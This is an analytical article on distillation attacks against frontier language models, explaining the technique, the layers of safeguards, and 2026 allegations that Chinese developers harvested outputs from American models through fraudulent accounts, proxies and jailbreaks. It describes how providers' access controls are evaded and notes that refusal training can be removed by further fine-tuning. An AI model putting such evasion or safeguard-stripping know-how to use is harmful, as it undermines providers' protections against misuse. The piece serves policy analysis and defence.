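# Distillation attacks on frontier language models: the national security case about missing safeguards, biological misuse and surveillance

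## What is a distillation attack, and which safeguards could a copy lack?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used the method since about 2015, mostly to make small, cheap models that perform almost as well as large ones. A distillation attack is large-scale distillation of a model whose owner forbids it, usually through disguised access. Many policy documents call this adversarial distillation.

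In 2026 these attacks became a national security issue in the United States. Several American AI companies reported large campaigns by Chinese developers, and a White House memorandum made the same charge in April. CyberScoop reported that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated it in a joint advisory in September. The complaint is partly commercial, because a rival gets for little money what cost a great deal to build. It is also about safety, because a student model might acquire the abilities of a frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given time) without the protections that keep the original from helping with, say, a biological weapon.

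That claim has been made in stronger and weaker forms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later says only that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is more cautious. Its February 2026 issue brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, says attackers can copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. To choose between these versions, we need to know what a student model acquires from its teacher and where the teacher's safeguards are.

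### From prompts to a trained student

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, the student model learned from those probabilities. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer, because they also show which alternatives came close.

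Companies that sell access to frontier models mostly return text rather than the model's probabilities for each possible next token, and many have restricted the probabilities they once offered because of the risk of extraction. *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a student model that learns to match the teacher's probabilities and one that has only the teacher's text and learns to reproduce it. Distillation attacks, as companies have described them, work from text.

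The student's developer gathers prompts in an area of interest, such as programming, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. A prompt and its reply make up an exchange, the unit companies usually use to measure the size of these campaigns. The developer then discards wrong or garbled replies and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model to imitate example answers. *DistillGuard* (2026), a test of defences against distillation, collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, fine-tuned a student on them and scored the student on three separate benchmarks.

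Libon and colleagues count only the prompts and the calls to the teacher model as costs to the attacker, because filtering and training happen on the attacker's machines, where the provider can't interfere. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, but an attacker with calls to spare can ask the same question again when the first answer was wrong.

The fine-tuning has an exact objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, give the standard version, which comes to this when written out token by token:

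minimise Σ −log p(reply token | prompt, earlier reply tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the teacher's reply up to that point. The sum covers every token in every collected reply, but not the prompts. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.99, that token adds about 0.01 to the total. At a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters in small steps to reduce the total, which makes the student increasingly likely to write what the teacher wrote.

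The formula depends on the teacher only through its replies, so a habit that never appears in the collected text has no effect on training. Refusals rarely appear when the prompts are all about programming, and a developer who wants a capable student has good reason to discard the few that do. Chen and colleagues add that the method supplies only good examples, so it doesn't teach the student what to avoid. The student is usually an existing model with whatever refusals it has already been taught, but even these may be lost. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that some students became easier to misuse after fine-tuning on a safer teacher's replies.

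A developer can also take a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. This is especially rich training material because it shows how to break a problem down, and many companies now hide or summarise it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two further uses of the teacher that don't require the student to imitate its prose. The teacher can clean a set of training data, or it can grade the student's attempts at a problem. The developer can use the grades for reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed or get good marks. The formula above does not cover training on grades, and marks on coding exercises presumably carry even less of the teacher's refusal behaviour than its written answers do.

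### Theft, permission and attack

Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, the internal parameters that are set in training and determine what the model writes. A thief who copied the weights would have the same model, including its refusals, and could run it immediately on suitable hardware. A distiller never sees the weights and produces a different model, which behaves like the teacher on the sorts of prompts in the collection.

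Companies protect a model's weights with cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes, but CNAS notes that distillation bypasses these defences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, lists security for the weights separately from the measures that protect a model in use. A distillation attacker gets access by using the model, as a customer would.

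In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) rejects the word "theft" for distillation. Distillers mostly receive the kind of output that anyone with an account could get. They often break the provider's terms of service, but on Sokhansanj's reading of US law, they face greater legal risk for using false identities and getting around a ban.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic says that frontier developers routinely distil their models into smaller ones for customers. CNAS notes that OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3. A distillation attack uses the same technique and differs only in lacking the developer's permission, though permission can be unclear. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's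 models to some degree, and said this was general practice among AI companies.

The Forum and CNAS define adversarial distillation differently. The Forum's definition covers any attacker and lists typical features: covert or indirect access, a view of the outputs only, and a breach of the developer's terms or licence. CNAS requires extraction at scale, unauthorised access to American systems, and the purpose of developing models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. A Californian start-up that collected millions of replies through fake accounts for its own product could meet the Forum's definition but would not meet CNAS's. A Chinese laboratory that did the same would meet both, whether or not its model had any military use.

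The CNAS wording suits a paper that recommends sanctions, but not a question about missing safeguards, because where a developer is based does not affect whether a student model keeps its teacher's protections. The useful parts are scale and lack of permission. Neither organisation includes the loss of safeguards in its definition, so proof of an attack is not proof that any safeguard was lost.

### Where the safeguards are

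Safeguards, broadly, are everything that keeps a model from helping with serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) surveys the practices of the Forum's members, and those most relevant to a copied model fall into four layers.

Refusal training is the innermost safeguard. Developers change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, such as turning down a request for bomb-making instructions, and then rewarding the answers that human or AI graders prefer. The change is shallow, and the Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples was sometimes enough to undo it.

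Filters are separate programs that screen prompts and replies, and they can stop an answer that the model has already begun to write. Some are ordinary language models instructed to look for harmful content, while others are classifiers trained for the job. A third type, the probe, reads the model's internal activity as it works. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of their own model, which suggests that the probes would be of little use on another developer's model.

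Account checks and monitoring form a layer beyond the filters. The company verifies who its customers are, keeps logs and looks for patterns across them, and passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. It can end a session or, in severe cases, go to the police. At the outermost layer, the company decides whom to serve and what to release, and it may offer the strongest version of a model only to selected partners.

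Two releases from June 2026 show how much a model's safety can depend on its outer layers. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the public version that followed less than three months later, with safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology. That version, Claude Fable 5, has the same base model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*. The two differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. *Behold Mythos!* explains that prompts to Fable 5 pass through classifiers that flag biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation.

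OpenAI relied even more on controlling access for a model designed for biologists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model is still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. The main safeguard is a review of each organisation that applies to use it. OpenAI monitors use after granting access, but runs no automated system that blocks unsafe replies in real time.

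A perfect copy of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, trained on its outputs, would answer advanced biology questions as freely as the original, and its new owner would decide who could ask them. The copy would still be less safe, because OpenAI's staff review applicants for access to the original, and training on the model's replies can't reproduce that review. Nor can it reproduce filters, logs, suspensions or release decisions. A student model can at best inherit refusal training, and its developer has to build the other three layers, which it may do well, badly or not at all.

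The outer layers do affect the student's training data, because they keep some answers out of it. If a filter blocks the teacher's answers about dangerous pathogens, the distiller cannot collect them, and the student must get any such knowledge elsewhere. The Forum also describes a protection inside the model that does not rely on refusal, in which developers remove hazardous material from the teacher's training data so that the teacher never learns it. A student cannot learn this material from such a teacher, although it may have already learned it in its own earlier training.

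### Open weights and the safeguard gap

The safeguards a developer can put around a student model depend on how it releases the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People who run such a model on their own machines have no account for the developer to suspend, and no filter unless they install one. A legitimate business may well install a free filter such as Meta's Llama Guard, but someone planning harm will not. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training, and no provider screens the examples they use.

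Anthropic warns in its statement that open release multiplies the risk from distilled models, because their capabilities then spread beyond any single government's control. This is true, but it applies equally to open-weight models made without distillation, so distillation is not responsible for the whole loss of protection.

The safeguard gap is the difference in protection between a teacher and a student that has gained similar abilities. Its size depends partly on the teacher, whose protection is never complete. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) says the leading American companies' layered efforts against misuse have had mixed success. The student's developer could close most of the gap by keeping the weights private and running serious filters and account checks, but could not do so if it published the weights. Because the gap depends on similar abilities, a student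 that has learned its teacher's fluency but none of its knowledge of virology leaves little gap in virology, however readily it answers.

### The national security argument in five steps

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, objects to adversarial distillation because it breaks the terms of use, gives Chinese developers a shortcut to the frontier and, most importantly in the foundation's view, produces models that end up in military and public security applications. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* also describes capabilities reaching these applications, and adds that they arrive stripped of safety and security constraints. Anthropic extends the concern to bioweapons and non-state actors. The argument depends on five things being true, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

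1. The copying happened. The accused developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, at scale and without permission.
2. Capability passed to the student, and in areas that bear on the harm in question. A student that only got better at designing web pages would not support a case about weapons.
3. The safeguards did not pass, and the student's developer did not build adequate ones of its own.
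4. The model reached harmful uses. A security service adopted it, or someone planning an attack could obtain it, and it gave them real help.
5. The harm would not have come anyway. The usual measure is uplift: how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other tools they have. Sokhansanj wants the US government to study whether open-weight models that are already available offer the same uplift. If they do, stopping distillation would prevent little of the harm.

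## What have companies and governments claimed, and on what evidence?

OpenAI began to complain privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). Companies and officials made the main public case in five statements between February and September 2026. Most of the evidence in these statements concerns the copying itself. There is much less support for the claim about missing safeguards, and its wording varies between statements.

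### The first disclosures, February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train the successor to R1. The News quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees work out ways around its access restrictions, through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically. This evidence concerns access and collection, and does not measure how much DeepSeek's models gained.

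Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI went further, telling the committee that safeguards are often lost when capabilities are copied through distillation, which allows more misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry. This is a general claim about distillation, not a finding about DeepSeek. OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, but DeepSeek added that restriction itself, so it is not evidence that copying removed safeguards.

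Anthropic published a far more detailed report on 23 February, accusing three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of this traffic involved agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades for use in reinforcement learning; "censorship-safe" versions of political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
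| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total exchanges, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than one per cent. The number of exchanges alone does not show how much a student model can learn from them.

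Anthropic says it made each attribution with high confidence. Besides the links in the table, it cites matching internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. It has passed technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, who can presumably check some of this evidence. The post describes the kinds of evidence but doesn't include the logs, so the public can't check it.

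Even the logs would not prove that a company trained on the replies it collected, because the provider cannot see the training. Anthropic comes closest to proving it in the case of MiniMax, whose campaign it detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but the speed of the switch, the volume of traffic and the narrow focus of the prompts make training by far the most likely purpose.

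Google also reported an attack that month, according to Lawfare, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. There is good reason to believe that large-scale unauthorised collection took place, because three competing companies described the same sort of activity and two of them traced accounts to employees of named developers.

Anthropic offers no evidence for its claim that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" Claude's protections. It describes no test in which a DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model answered a dangerous request that Claude would refuse. It also does not compare one of these models before and after distillation, which would be the most direct evidence because it would show whether the model had a safeguard to lose. The claim is an inference from how distillation works. That inference is sound for filters and account checks, which the copied text does not contain,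 but less certain for refusals.

Anthropic criticized Chinese safeguards before it made any of these accusations. In written answers after a June 2025 hearing, published in U.S. Congress (2025), it contrasted American and Chinese approaches to safety and told a House committee that Chinese models like DeepSeek "often lack basic safeguards". If Chinese developers put less work into safeguards, their models would lack them with or without distillation.

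Anthropic says that foreign laboratories "can" feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but it names no agency that has done so. Its closest example is DeepSeek's request for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted the rewritten questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. That would be evidence of censorship in a chatbot rather than surveillance. The example also fits poorly with the argument about lost safeguards, because Claude produced the material with all its safeguards in place.

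Anthropic briefly addresses the last step, whether the harm would have happened anyway, when it says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It does not estimate how large that part is.

### The White House memorandum and the Alibaba letter

The accusation became government policy on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Its main charge, as quoted by Asia Times, was that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns against American models. Kratsios wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

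Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they detected adversarial distillation from China on their platforms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Officials may also have their own evidence. The memorandum promises American companies access to government intelligence about the attacks, according to 4o4 AI, a website summarising an Ars Technica report.

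Kratsios conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a point that later retellings often leave out. His concern was that they could look comparable on selected benchmarks and sell for a fraction of the price. The weapons argument requires a stronger claim, since those benchmarks may have nothing to do with biology.

Kratsios makes a stronger claim about safeguards than Anthropic, which describes protections that fail to carry over. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* quotes him as saying that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". That claim calls for evidence of intent, such as training designed to undo refusals, but he names no developer or model in that sentence. It is also unclear why distillation would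 be needed, since any developer that controls a model's weights can train refusals out of it, however the model was made.

Anthropic made its largest accusation next, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Reuters' account of the letter, carried by The Standard. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

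Those figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, more than in the whole DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic reported in February. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is only about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so Anthropic relies on patterns across accounts. The Alibaba total therefore depends on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly. "Affiliated with" is also a looser description than the February references to specific researchers and senior staff.

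Anthropic also wrote in the letter that distillation helps China catch up with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to selected organisations. The campaign ended a few days before Anthropic released a model of that class to the public, so the replies presumably came from versions of Claude weaker than Mythos Preview. They could still have helped Alibaba narrow the gap.

### The September advisory

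The most specific official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI.

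Much of the advisory's attribution section lists what each company sought or took. DeepSeek sought help with legal tasks, writing, question answering and agentic functions. Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2. The agencies date Alibaba's activity to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter, and say it covered software engineering, customer-service dialogue, and the creation of images and characters. StepFun wanted coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) recounts that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' chain-of-thought reasoning.

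Some of the alleged conduct is not distillation in the ordinary sense. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own internal software work and tried to make the tool respond as though it were a MiniMax product. This may well still break Anthropic's terms.

The agencies give no sources for the lists. They do cite DeepSeek's technical report, but to dispute the company's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3, which they call misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes later passages in the advisory on MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and on DeepSeek's prompts asking a model to narrate its reasoning. Anthropic had already reported both in its February post, so the advisory is probably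 repeating Anthropic's evidence on these points rather than independently confirming it. The findings about StepFun and Z.AI, and much of the detail about Gemini and Grok, go beyond that post.

The advisory contributes little to the argument about safeguards. Its executive summary and findings on individual companies do not mention biology, surveillance or protections missing from the student models. The word "safeguards" there refers to the American providers' own controls, which the Chinese companies evade to get access. Help Net Security and SecureWorld describe the later parts, on techniques and defences, and neither reports anything about biological weapons, surveillance or unsafe student models. The harms the agencies stress in the summary are shorter development times and lower costs for Chinese companies, and a threat to American technological leadership.

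The NSA makes a broader claim in its announcement of the advisory, which Intelligence Community News reprints in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agency says that advances in Chinese models improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities. This argument about harmful use depends only on the models' capabilities, so it would also apply to a Chinese model with excellent safeguards against public misuse. The announcement gives no example of a distilled model in military use.

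The agencies are also cautious about the role of the Chinese state. They say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which means that the government probably knew about the activity, not that it directed it. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies and describes the practice as something that Beijing tacitly encourages.

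### Do the advisory's dates fit?

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve models did not exist by then, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions, several of which it released under the same names.

| American model on the list | Release | Next DeepSeek version |
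|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

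Later versions easily explain part of the list. DeepSeek updated V3 a month after Claude 3.7 came out, and released V3.1 about six weeks after Grok 4. Other intervals leave little time to collect replies, filter them and train on them. The May update of R1 came only six days after Claude Sonnet 4, and V3.1 came two weeks after GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits only if "V3" includes V3.2, released in December 2025.

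That reading explains the list of models but not the agencies' dates. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, so nobody outside their developers was distilling them by the middle of that year. Either the period is wrong or some of the models don't belong on the list. The agencies may have taken a list of every American model that DeepSeek queried over a longer period and linked them all to the company's two best-known products.

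The dates matter most for the original R1, the model that shook stock markets and started the argument. Of the twelve models, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini", a name that OpenAI never used. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and none of these three is. OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model available when DeepSeek was developing R1, is not on the list. The dates also matter for the $5.6 million figure, which describes the V3 of December 2024. If distillation made that figure misleading, the replies must have come from the same few older models, or from others that the agencies do not name.

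The agencies make smaller slips elsewhere. They list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but MiniMax released M2 some weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A later update to M2 could explain this. The agencies also list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as separate sources for Moonshot, although Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not forbid training another model on the model's outputs. Moonshot needed no false account to use it, and distilling it would not be an attack in any usual sense. Its inclusion suggests that the agencies recorded every American model that Moonshot used, whether or not the owner objected.

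None of this gives much reason to doubt that the companies collected replies on a large scale, because records of who queried which model could be accurate even if the agencies were careless in matching them to products. But the advisory is weak evidence that any particular named model learned from another, and tracing a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard to its source would require establishing that.

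### Denials and interests

China's government has rejected the accusations. Its foreign ministry called the White House's claims "slander" in April, according to 4o4 AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that after the September advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. As reported, neither reply disputes a specific account, date or number.

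The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's. None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment. Their silence is not an admission, and they may have legal reasons for it, but it leaves the American account of the logs without a detailed rebuttal.

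The accusers have much to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars on computing infrastructure and charge for their best services, so a cheap rival with similar abilities threatens their income whatever its safeguards. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute to investors' interest in how well a company can defend its lead against Chinese competitors. Anthropic also has a policy interest, having long supported limits on chip exports to China. It argues in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for these limits, because both training and large-scale distillation require advanced chips.

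CyberScoop adds that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations, who say the companies illegally trained models on their work. These lawsuits weaken the companies' moral complaint about copying, but they don't affect whether a distilled model is safe.

U.S. officials want to protect an American lead in AI, but accusing China also carried a diplomatic risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) observed that the April memorandum could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

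The companies' commercial interest is a weak reason to dismiss their evidence of copying, because they have shared technical indicators with competitors and officials who could find mistakes. It is a better reason to be cautious about their claim on safeguards, which is a prediction about their rivals' products that anyone with access to those products can test.

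## How much capability does a student model gain?

American companies can count the replies that a distiller collects, but they can't see what the student model learns from them. Researchers have measured this with other models by training a student on a teacher's text and then testing it. The gains can be very large in a narrow skill such as mathematics, but they are smaller and harder to measure across a broad range of abilities. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their models gained.

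### Four ways to use a teacher

CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train a weaker one: writing synthetic data, supplying chains of thought, cleaning data and grading.

Synthetic data is material that the teacher model writes on request, such as programming tasks with solutions. Developers want it because the supply of good text on the internet is limited. They can use it in fine-tuning and in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict text. It can add facts and skills that the student's other data lacked.

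*The Distillation Game* (2026) directly tests how much a student model gains from chains of thought, which show the method behind an answer. It compares versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, fine-tuned either on questions with bare answers or on worked reasoning from one of three commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). Before fine-tuning, the student scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on bare answers raised the score to 3.43%, and training on worked reasoning raised it to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher.

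The starting score is suspiciously low, since Meta reports about 78% for its own instruction-tuned version of the same model. The untrained student probably failed to give answers in the expected form, then learned that form as well as the method from the teachers' text. The gains were also much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training on answers alone raised the student's score from 1% to 11%, and training on worked reasoning raised it to between 12% and 16%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

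Cleaning improves the training data a developer already has without adding new subject matter. The teacher removes duplicates and junk from pre-training text, or finds subtle mistakes in worked solutions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks most distillation is fairly harmless work of this sort. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on his site Interconnects, he describes developers using many of a teacher's tokens to produce a few good ones for training.

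In reinforcement learning, a teacher model's grades matter most when answers are hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable grader to check that a large piece of software still has every feature after being converted to another programming language. The student can only build on things it sometimes gets right. It isn't limited to the teacher's own solutions, though, so it could overtake the teacher at tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

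Lambert doubts that Chinese developers gain much from using American models as graders. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that such grading is messy, and that a model like Claude Fable costs too much to use this way at scale. He thinks DeepSeek asked Claude for so few grades that the company was probably running an experiment or getting its own grader started.

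### The prompts decide which skills pass

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reports that the students picked up ChatGPT's style and that human raters found them competitive with ChatGPT. On tests of ability, however, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the replies did not cover well.

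Newer experiments contradict the common short version of this finding, that students copy style but not ability. The qualification about coverage, that a developer who wants a student to gain a skill has to query the teacher model about that skill many times and in many variations, has held up better. Lambert says that good prompts are now often the hardest part of the data to get. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field, and gives the example of a research-level physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

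Training for one skill can also leave another unchanged or make it worse. *ReAD* (2026) measures these side effects by distilling a student towards a single skill, testing it on all the others, and repeating the process with budgets of 20 million to 150 million tokens.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained copies of one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the outputs of three teachers and found that no single teacher produced the best student on every task. The student of a reasoning model wrote the best summaries, scoring 75.1 against 71.0 for the student of a larger teacher. The larger teacher's student was best at classifying articles, scoring 66.3 against 55.3 and 57.8 for the other two. On short articles, students of an ordinary instruction-following model scored 74 for staying faithful to the text, while the reasoning model's students scored 55.

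A stronger teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before distillation. On those tasks, the teacher's strength was a poor guide to choosing one. Lambert reports that in open model development, too, the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

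MiniMax's 13 million exchanges about coding and tool use are good evidence that it wanted a model that was better at both, but they provide very little evidence about other subjects, including biology.

### Counting the tokens

Lambert also made the best-known estimate of how much text the three companies named in Anthropic's February report obtained. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of the 16 million exchanges, which gave a rounded total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens.

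CNAS compares this total with the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that data at 6.4 billion tokens, based on 800,000 examples at an assumed 8,000 tokens each. The Claude total is 23 to 62 times larger.

According to CNAS, the Claude text exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies. That is an exaggeration. Two orders of magnitude would be a factor of 100, which even the undivided total doesn't reach, and an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times larger than R1's data. The real shares were also very unequal:

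| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |

DeepSeek thus got less text from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1. *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the company's technical paper, lists the number and average length of the examples in each subject. Multiplying these gives a better figure for R1's data, 4.3 billion tokens. The Claude total is 35 to 93 times larger than that, which is closer to CNAS's description, but DeepSeek's share is still smaller than R1's data.

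These estimates all depend on Lambert's guess about the length of an exchange. In agentic work, a request usually repeats the conversation so far, including any files, so a count of tokens per exchange can include the same text many times, as well as text Claude did not write. DeepSeek's requests for grades and reworded political questions were probably much shorter than a programming session, so its real total is probably lower than the one in the table.

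Even an exact count would not measure how much the student models learned. Tokens spent on cleaning or grading may never enter the training data, and some replies cover things the student can already do. But a small dataset can change a model a great deal if it contains the right material. Epoch AI points out that R1's fine-tuning data was enough to turn a base model, which has only been pre-trained, into a competent reasoner.

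The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. He therefore concludes that the amount taken from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, meaning everything done to it after pre-training. But he expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next major model. He also warns that a teacher's outputs often make a student worse for reasons nobody predicted, so using them well is a research problem.

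### Measurements of distilled models

The clearest public measurements come from students that DeepSeek made itself. It used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune several smaller open-weight models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with R1's:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
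| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, both active and inactive. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%.

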